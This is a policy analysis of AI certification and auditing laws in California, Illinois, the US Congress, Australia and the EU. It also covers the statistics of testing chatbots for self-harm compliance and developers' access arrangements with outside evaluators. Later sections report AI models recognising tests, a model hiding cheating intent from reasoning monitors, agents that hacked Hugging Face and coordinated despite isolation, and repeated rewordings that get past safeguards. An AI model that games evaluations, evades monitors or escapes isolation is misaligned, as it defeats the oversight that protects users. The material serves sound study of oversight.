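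The ban on fees that depend on the result is sensible, but it leaves the main problem from the Gujarat trial in place, because a company can still respond to a strict report by hiring a different auditor the next year.

Two other losses matter more for behavior standards. The June 2026 version required the commission to write two levels of standards, a minimum for compliance with state law and an "advanced" level for systems that go well beyond it. Under the final law, the state sets criteria for the assessors but no longer has to write a standard for the models. The legislature also replaced an earlier draft's audit of whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, reliability and so on with an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. That is closer to certifying a management system than to certifying what a chatbot says.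 An IVO must still know how to assess a model's risks, so it could test behavior if a client asked it to.

### A register for auditors

The companion law, AB 1405, covers anyone who sells such audits, whether or not they are an IVO. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits. To register, an auditor mainly has to supply information, such as its certifications, procedures and a description of its services in up to 500 words. The agency doesn't have to assess whether the auditor is competent. It can investigate complaints, and it can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

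Auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who worked on its subject for the client in the past 12 months. The people conducting an audit may not seek a job with the client while it is under way. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The legislature dropped that rule, so they can start negotiating for a job the day after the audit ends.

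A licensed accounting firm that follows its profession's own rules automatically satisfies the law's requirements on independence and on the content of reports. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about accountants. This special treatment avoids duplication, but it may favor large firms that know a lot about internal controls but less about chatbots.

The register could be expensive for a small market. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so the legislature could subsidize the register.

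An auditor gives its report to the company it audited. AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish the report or send it to the state.

### Who wanted the bills, and who didn't

Fathom sponsored SB 813, and its supporters included the children's group Children Now, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysis quotes their reasons. The Alliance for Secure AI wanted a standing commission to update technical standards because requirements written into a statute can be obsolete before they take effect. Omidyar Network (2026) backed both bills as complementary measures. It described a system much like the one Hadfield and Clark proposed, in which the state sets the outcomes and accredited experts verify them, but the law that passed has no state-set outcomes.

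The technology association TechNet opposed SB 813. It expected each state to define best practice differently, and feared that some of the definitions might be technically incompatible. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the public comment and court review that apply to ordinary regulations.

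Both complaints were reasonable, and the author removed the commission and its standards before the bill passed. It is unclear whether the complaints caused the change. The resulting law gives developers little reason to take part, although it also leaves opponents little to object to.

The Chamber, TechNet and two other industry groups had opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, arguing that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards of conduct. The committee concluded that this, more than a lack of interest, explained why California had never required an AI audit. But the profession won't grow much until somebody has to hire auditors. The two laws make the most sense as groundwork for a later mandate, because they address who may audit before requiring any audits. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*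 (2026) reports that Governor Newsom called for safeguards at the signing and urged the federal government to pass national rules.

### Audits for companion chatbots

California's legislature has repeatedly dropped outside audits from AI bills while keeping other rules. SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A draft would also have required regular independent audits of these chatbots. SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced models, lost an annual audit requirement before it passed. A third bill, AB 1064, would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. It also lost its audit clause, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025.

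In 2026 legislators tried again with two bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119. The bills would require every operator to undergo an independent audit each year, and the Attorney General would set professional standards for the auditors. The Attorney General could also pass specified findings to public prosecutors. Both bills were still pending in the legislature when the Assembly committee described them on July 1.

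These come closest of the California proposals to certifying everyday AI behavior. An auditor would check compliance with rules about how a chatbot behaves with vulnerable children, and a prosecutor might learn of failures. Such audits could start before AB 1405's register opens, because the bill doesn't delay audits under other laws that take effect earlier. But the audits would be annual, so a chatbot could pass one and behave quite differently two months later.

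### Illinois requires the audit

In July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party every year to check that they do.

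The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades control. The law therefore leaves out the rope example and nearly everything else in OpenAI's Model Spec.

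An auditor must be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises without taking notes. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls.

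No public authority licenses the auditors or has the power under the law to disqualify lenient ones. In the German system and New York's car inspections, a lax checker could be disqualified. The developer also writes most of the standard. The law lists topics that the framework must cover but lets the developer define its own risk thresholds and choose its safeguards. A developer could therefore commit to little and still meet its commitments, as clients of the privacy-seal company TRUSTe could.

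The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General can ask for the report, but the law entitles them only to a version with the permitted redactions. That makes it harder for them to judge whether a favorable summary is fair.

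Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine is probably less of a threat than the publicity.

Still, Illinois solved the problem that made the British press scheme fail, because a large developer can't avoid the audit by declining to join. Companies that would otherwise face two sets of audits can follow a federal law instead, if Illinois has designated it as equivalent. A federal law can qualify only if its audit requirements are about as strict as the state's.

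### Other states and Congress

Virginia passed a law ordering a study of the IVO idea, with a report due on November 1, 2026. Ohio and Minnesota have considered bills that would have the state license IVOs, much as California is now due to designate them. In its objections to SB 813, TechNet also pointed to a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5.

One organization, Fathom, has promoted this idea in many of the legislatures that have taken it up. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of Fathom, credits the group with developing the IVO model and welcomes its spread. Fathom's promotion doesn't count against the model, but it makes the number of bills better evidence of the group's reach than of how well the idea has survived independent scrutiny. Virginia's choice to study the model first seems sensible given how little anyone knows about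 AI certifiers in practice.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have required large developers to undergo twice-yearly audits by licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) and shielded the IVOs from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It would also have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years, as ML Strategies (2026) explains. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

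DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's main rules for developers would have expired after three years. An expiry date forces Congress to look at the results, but it also weakens the certifiers' incentives. Certifiers would have less to fear from losing a license that may be worthless in three years, and fewer organizations would invest in the staff and equipment to earn one.

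Obernolte introduced a fuller version in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Scott Franklin as another). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) text has two levels of checking. Large developers need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also need an IVO. For them, the scheme would work like this:

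1. An official in the Commerce Department licenses an IVO after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments.
2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
3. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond. The IVO then has 7 days to judge whether that is enough.
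5. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model.

Sending the report directly to the government improves on the approaches in Illinois and California, because the developer can't soften it first. The Commerce Department may also order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. These could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks, although the bill doesn't require them to be regular or random.

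The bill is weaker on dealing with IVOs that do poor work. Commerce must revoke the license if a model that the IVO verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended a proper fix. The threat of revocation is a strong incentive on paper, but if only two or three organizations can do the work, revoking one license could leave developers without an assessor. People harmed by a careless IVO would also have little recourse, because they could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. French patients, by comparison, could sue TÜV Rheinland for negligence over its inspections of PIP breast implants. One argument for the immunity is that a small nonprofit might refuse to assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt it, but Congress could cap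 damages instead.

The IVO requirement doesn't begin until a year after Commerce licenses the first IVO that can take on a client. India's gaming rules had a similar condition, and the ministry never approved anyone. The FRONTIER Act would do better than India's rules if Commerce licensed no one, because its ordinary annual audit doesn't depend on a license.

What an IVO would assess is also hard to define. A developer's protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. One examiner could put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and both could defend their figures. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns more generally that evaluations that measure what assessors intend are notoriously difficult to build.

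None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Some developers want to go further. The Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block unsafe releases, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Anthropic also suggested pooled funding for evaluators, so that they wouldn't depend on any one developer. None of the American laws and bills described here requires pooled funding, although it has the best experimental support of the proposals. Amodei's plan would test four areas, which are cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, so it would also leave out ordinary conversations.

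### Constitutional limits on private power

American courts limit how much government power legislatures can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission decided on them. The main test since then has been whether the private body is subordinate to a public authority. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the securities industry's self-regulator probably can't expel a firm before the government has a chance to review the decision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say.

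The FRONTIER Act looks fairly safe by this test, because an IVO can recommend changes and issue warnings, but only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model. The German arrangement would be harder to copy at the federal level, because an American agency that had to defer to a private body's ratings, as Germany's state commission does, might no longer have the final say. Letting a certifier keep a model off the market by refusing to certify it would be riskier still, unless the developer could appeal to a public authority that decided the matter afresh. State constitutions have their own rules on delegation, which some state courts apply more strictly.

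### Australia lets the industry write first

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for their part of the internet, such as social media, search engines or app stores, and must consult the public. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, registers a code if it gives the community appropriate safeguards. If it doesn't, the Commissioner can refuse it and write a binding standard instead. A registered code applies to the whole sector, including companies that had no part in drafting it.

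The Commissioner used this power early. By mid-2023 the industry had submitted eight codes on the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The Commissioner registered five and refused two, which covered messaging services and a broad group of websites, apps and file storage, mainly because the drafts didn't commit enough of these services to detecting known child abuse material. The Commissioner postponed a decision on the eighth code, for search engines, because Microsoft and Google had begun adding generative AI to search after the industry drafted it. The industry revised the code to cover AI, and the Commissioner registered it that September.

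The backstop worked, but the standards that replaced the refused codes did not take effect until December 2024, about a year and a half after the refusals. They also covered some generative AI services that could produce the prohibited material.

A second set of codes deals with content unsuitable for children. The Commissioner registered several of them in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. They require providers of AI companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexually explicit conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Companies that ignore a direction to comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

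These are binding rules about what a chatbot may say to a user, and the industry wrote the first draft. They have no equivalent of the FSF to certify chatbots before or after release. Companies assess their own risks and the regulator investigates. A company therefore can't pay a lenient certifier for protection, but the Commissioner's staff must find violations themselves or rely on complaints. The codes also cover what minors must not see in more detail than how a model should respond to an adult in distress. Testing the latter would require clauses more like OpenAI's.

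### The European Union uses two systems

The EU's AI Act follows Europe's approach to regulating medical devices and machinery. The law sets general requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. Two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, turn these requirements into technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a harmonized standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company that chooses not to follow the standard must show compliance another way.

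Under the EU AI Act, companies assess their own systems for most high-risk uses. They need a notified body, the kind of private certifier that approved the PIP implants, mainly when the AI is part of a product that already requires one. Some biometric systems also need one if the company hasn't fully applied harmonized standards. Certificates last up to four or five years. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, but changes the company planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. This is a practical way to handle updates, though the certifier has to approve behavior it hasn't yet been able to test.

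The standards were late, which shows a weakness of relying on private drafters. Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Without the delay, companies would have had legal duties but not the standards meant to explain them. A law that relies on a behavior standard should therefore specify what applies if the drafters miss their deadline.

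General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, fall under separate rules. Their developers have had duties since August 2, 2025, but have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026. Independent experts wrote a code of practice with input from hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

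A company that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with the law, so it gains much less by refusing than a British newspaper gains by staying out of a recognized regulator. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and concentrates on four severe risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale harmful manipulation. It generally calls for developers to bring in independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The evaluators don't issue a certificate, and the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers directly.

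### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who supervises | Mandatory? | What a certificate or audit earns | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, amended 2025 version | Private body, under a plan | The same private body | Attorney General | No | Presumption of reasonable care | Mainly severe risks |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, as signed | Auditors, drawing on existing standards | Registered auditors and IVOs | Government Operations Agency | No | Some weight in court | Mainly company controls |
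| AB 2023 and SB 1119, as of July 2026 | Legislature | Independent auditors | Attorney General | Yes | Compliance with the law | Everyday behavior of companion chatbots |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, on topics set by law | Auditor the developer hires | Nobody licenses auditors; Attorney General enforces | Yes, from 2028 | Compliance with the law | Severe risks |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, within federal minimums | Auditors; licensed IVOs for the largest | Commerce Department | Yes | Compliance with the law | Severe risks |
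| Australian codes | Industry, or the regulator if it refuses a code | Companies, then the regulator | eSafety Commissioner | Yes | No certificate | Everyday behavior, mainly toward minors |
| EU high-risk rules | CEN and CENELEC | Mostly the company; notified bodies for some | National authorities | Yes, from late 2027 | Access to the market | Listed uses and products |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | Developer, often with outside evaluators | AI Office | Code no, legal duties yes | No certificate; signing helps show compliance | Mainly severe risks in the safety chapter |

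Lawmakers have been more willing to require outside checks for severe risks than for everyday behavior. This is understandable, because a biological attack would be far worse than a bad answer about dizziness, and large developers have supported rules on catastrophes. But everyday behavior is easier to measure. An auditor can send a chatbot hundreds of messages written as if by a distressed teenager and count the failures, but can't observe how often a model causes a catastrophe. In the table, only the California chatbot bills combined compulsory private audits with a subject that auditors could test in this way.

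## What outside testing of deployed AI models can establish

A certifying body can measure how often one version of a chatbot breaks a clause in the kinds of conversation it tests. It can't show that the chatbot never breaks the clause, and the result may no longer hold after the developer updates the model. Film examiners have neither problem. The measurement can still support a certificate if the certifier claims no more than its tests show and the developer can't influence the tests.

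### From a clause to graded conversations

OpenAI's rule that a model must not encourage or enable self-harm is a good candidate for certification, because it applies wherever the model runs and OpenAI has published examples of compliant and violating answers. The certifier would begin by turning the rule into test cases, such as a user who has lost a job and asks where to buy rope. A usable test would need hundreds more, with users who differ in age, language, what they ask for and how openly they mention suicide. It would also need harmless requests, such as a sailor's question about rope, so that a model couldn't get a perfect score by answering every question about rope with a crisis line.

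Bad test cases are common even for simple subjects. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped each with close variants. They dropped the questions that people found too hard, which left 251 groups. An audit then removed 115 of those for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and unreliable grading. A certifier should expect to discard at least as large a share of cases about distressed users, because people agree less about whether a reply shows enough concern than about how many mugs are in a picture.

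The certifier also has to test a fixed version of the model, including any instructions and memory that the developer adds. A model's name doesn't reliably identify the version. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, used a model called Gemini 3.5 Flash while selecting their questions. By the time they ran the evaluation, Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left 3.5 Flash out. An outside certifier would need a dated copy that the developer promised not to change, and would have to check through ordinary accounts that the public was getting the same version.

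A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the certifier should run each case more than once. In longer cases, a person or another AI model has to play the user and react to the replies.

A test can produce thousands of replies, so an AI model would probably do most of the grading, with people checking its work. Kelly and colleagues used a Google model as the judge and had an Anthropic model review the answers the judge had marked as failures. The reviewer flagged only 3% of these as possibly correct. That is encouraging, but a certifier would worry more about violations the judge had wrongly passed, and would have to check for those separately.

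Human graders are also imperfect. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that mental health experts who assessed ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A certifier could reduce the problem by having two clinicians grade each doubtful reply and a third settle disagreements. It could also limit the certificate to failures that nearly everyone recognizes, such as naming shops that sell rope, but it would then miss colder replies that technically break no rule.

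An AI judge's false violations are easier to catch than the violations it misses. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of good replies, 1,000 replies produce about ten false violations, which a person can review in an hour. Finding the missed violations means reading a large share of the other 990 replies.

### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the certifier runs 1,000 independent conversations and finds no violation. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

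(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

A model that failed in more than 0.3% of conversations would produce at least one failure in 1,000 tests more than 95% of the time. Dividing three by the number of tests gives about the same limit. If the tests find no failures and users have 10 million similar conversations a day, the result allows, at that level of confidence, up to 30,000 failures a day, though the true number could be far lower.

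| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 300,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 30,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | About 3,000 |
| 3 million | About 0.0001% | About 10 |

Some clauses apply to far more conversations than others. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was roughly 1.2 million people a week. If each had one such conversation, a failure rate of 0.3% would affect 3,600 people a week.

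Someone then has to choose a pass mark. If the standard allows violations in at most one conversation in 200, a certifier running 1,000 tests could accept no more than one violation and be 95% confident that the model meets it. A model with a violation rate of one in 1,000, five times better than required, would fail this test about 26% of the time. With 5,000 tests, the certifier could accept 16 violations and this model would almost always pass, so more testing protects careful developers as well as users.

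The pass mark also depends on how hard the test cases are. OpenAI reported in the same month that an updated GPT-5 complied in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Because these conversations were chosen for their difficulty, the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. If a standard allowed failures in "at most one in 200" cases without specifying the cases, a certifier could raise its pass rate by choosing easier ones.

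### Why real use can be worse than the test

The upper bound holds only if the certifier drew its sample at random from users' real conversations. It usually can't, because the developer holds the records and users have a right to privacy. If the certifier writes its own cases, the bound applies only to similar conversations, and an unusual kind that nobody thought of could have a much higher failure rate.

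Tests also provide less information if they resemble each other. Suppose the 1,000 conversations are 50 scenarios in 20 wordings each, and the model passes or fails each scenario regardless of wording. The certifier has then run the equivalent of 50 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

Kelly and colleagues put each of 544 questions to 18 models six times, then calculated the chance that four of the six answers, picked at random, would all be right. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but has only a one in three chance of getting all four right. The researchers then required the same of groups of four related questions, so a model had to get all 16 answers right to succeed on a group. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only about 86% on the group measure.

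Still, 86% is better than randomly scattered errors would produce. A model with a 3% chance of error on each answer would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore have clustered on particular questions, so a certifier would probably learn more from a new scenario than from repeating an old one. The scores don't carry over to self-harm, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

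Their questions each took a single message, whereas people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) found that models performed 39% worse on average when a task was spread over several messages instead of given all at once. The study covered tasks such as writing code, not safety. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could also weaken as a conversation grew longer, so that ChatGPT might point a user to a suicide hotline at first and give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. Two months later, OpenAI reported that in its own tests an updated model stayed above 95% reliability in longer conversations, an improvement that still allows failures in up to one conversation in 20.

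Deliberate misuse weakens the bound further, because a user who wants a forbidden answer keeps trying. If each new wording had a 0.3% chance of working, someone who tried 100 of them would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. A wording that works can also spread online, and the model may then fail for nearly everyone who copies it. A certifier would need skilled attackers to test for this. It could then report, for example, that five people had tried for a week without success, which is useful to know but doesn't give a failure rate.

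A model may also behave better because it recognizes the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people 92%. Current models are much more capable, so they are probably at least as good at recognizing tests. Apollo Research is a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behavior.

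Testers can make their messages more realistic, but the best check is probably to compare test results with real use. A certifier could grade a random sample of real conversations, with names and other identifying details removed. If the model broke the clause ten times as often in those conversations as in the test, the test was misleading, whether because the model recognized it or because the cases were too easy.

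Another possible check is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, since a model may mention there that it suspects a test. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that gives a reason for caution. Researchers penalized a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to hide its intent but still cheated at a significant rate, so an examiner who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. This matters less for a chatbot's advice, where the certifier can grade the reply itself, than for AI agents that carry out long tasks, where a grader may see only the finished work.

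### A certificate that expires

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They also recommend occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. For the self-harm clause, a certifier might repeat the full test for every new model, run 1,000 fresh cases after a smaller update, and send a few dozen messages through ordinary accounts every day to detect unannounced changes.

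Frequent retesting gives a substandard model more chances to pass by luck. Under the rule that allows one violation in 1,000 tests, a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 200 conversations has about a 4% chance of passing. If a developer submitted ten slightly different versions of that model, the chance that at least one would pass is about one in three. The certifier should therefore take earlier attempts into account, and the developer should have to disclose any made with other certifiers.

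An accurate certificate would be quite narrow. It might state with 95% confidence that a particular version of a model, with particular settings, broke the self-harm clause in at most one in 200 English conversations of up to 20 messages, when testers played adults who weren't trying to get around its safeguards. Certifying a model therefore differs from rating a film or game, where the result can be a simple age label such as "16".

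| | Film or game on disc | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner sees | All of a film, much of a game | A tiny sample of possible conversations |
| Changes after the examination | Few | Frequent, sometimes under the same name |
| Reaction to being examined | None | The model may recognize the test |
| Main judgment | How the content affects children | What counts as a violation, and how many are acceptable |
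| Repeating the examination | Another panel can watch the same film | Another tester needs the same version and settings |

Games are in between, because their chat and purchases may change after release. AI certifiers have one advantage over film panels: they can run a test thousands of times and calculate a margin of error, which is impossible for a panel's view that a film suits 12-year-olds.

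### What developers let outsiders see

Anyone can test a public chatbot through an ordinary account, but a certifier needs the developer's cooperation to freeze a version, read the model's reasoning or draw test cases from real conversations. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn of 2026 mostly concern severe risks and the companies' internal use of AI, but they show what terms developers currently accept.

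In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But it can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

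METR used its access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on site for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

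METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that there were redactions, and to state whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but can't check METR's reasoning. A behavior certificate should need fewer redactions, because a chatbot's replies to users contain few trade secrets. The certifier would mainly have to keep its own test cases secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

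Redactions depend heavily on the subject. In a pilot from February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no company redacted other information important to the conclusions.

Anthropic's redaction rights haven't stopped METR from criticizing it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed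 that the risk was low but said Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. A certifier may likewise need to say that a product seems acceptable but the developer's evidence for it does not.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors published some of the agreements' terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

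| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks; OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
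| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* includes two terms that a certification law could copy. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Another term, which requires OpenAI to approve the individual assessors, is riskier. It lets OpenAI screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest, but a developer in a certification scheme might use the same power to keep out a strict examiner.

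Under its terms, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This is better than silence, but Apollo still can't report a hidden problem on an employee's word alone.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program falls well short of this. One complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.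 Mowshowitz reasonably concludes that the assessors are credible but that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use. In certification, however, a developer whose model failed could use that time to fix the cases it failed, and only the passing score would be published. The certifier should publish the first score too, and retest with new cases.

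Access inside the company matters most for dangers that arise there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. For the self-harm clause, the finished model is the right thing to test. The certifier would gain more from access to usage records than from placing staff at the developer's office, but would need to keep that access after the first test. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months.

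### Who pays for the tests

The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident shows how an assessor can depend on a developer without charging it a fee. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the inquiry, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 700 agents that should have been isolated from one another had managed to communicate and coordinate. The inquiry used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

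Free credits give an assessor less reason to please the developer than a fee would, because the assessor can't keep them as profit. But the developer can limit testing by limiting the credits, and an assessor that expects to need more next year has some reason to stay on good terms with the developer. METR's analysis also relied on a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. Such a model might share the agents' blind spots or grade them too leniently, so a certifier should use grading models from more than one developer.

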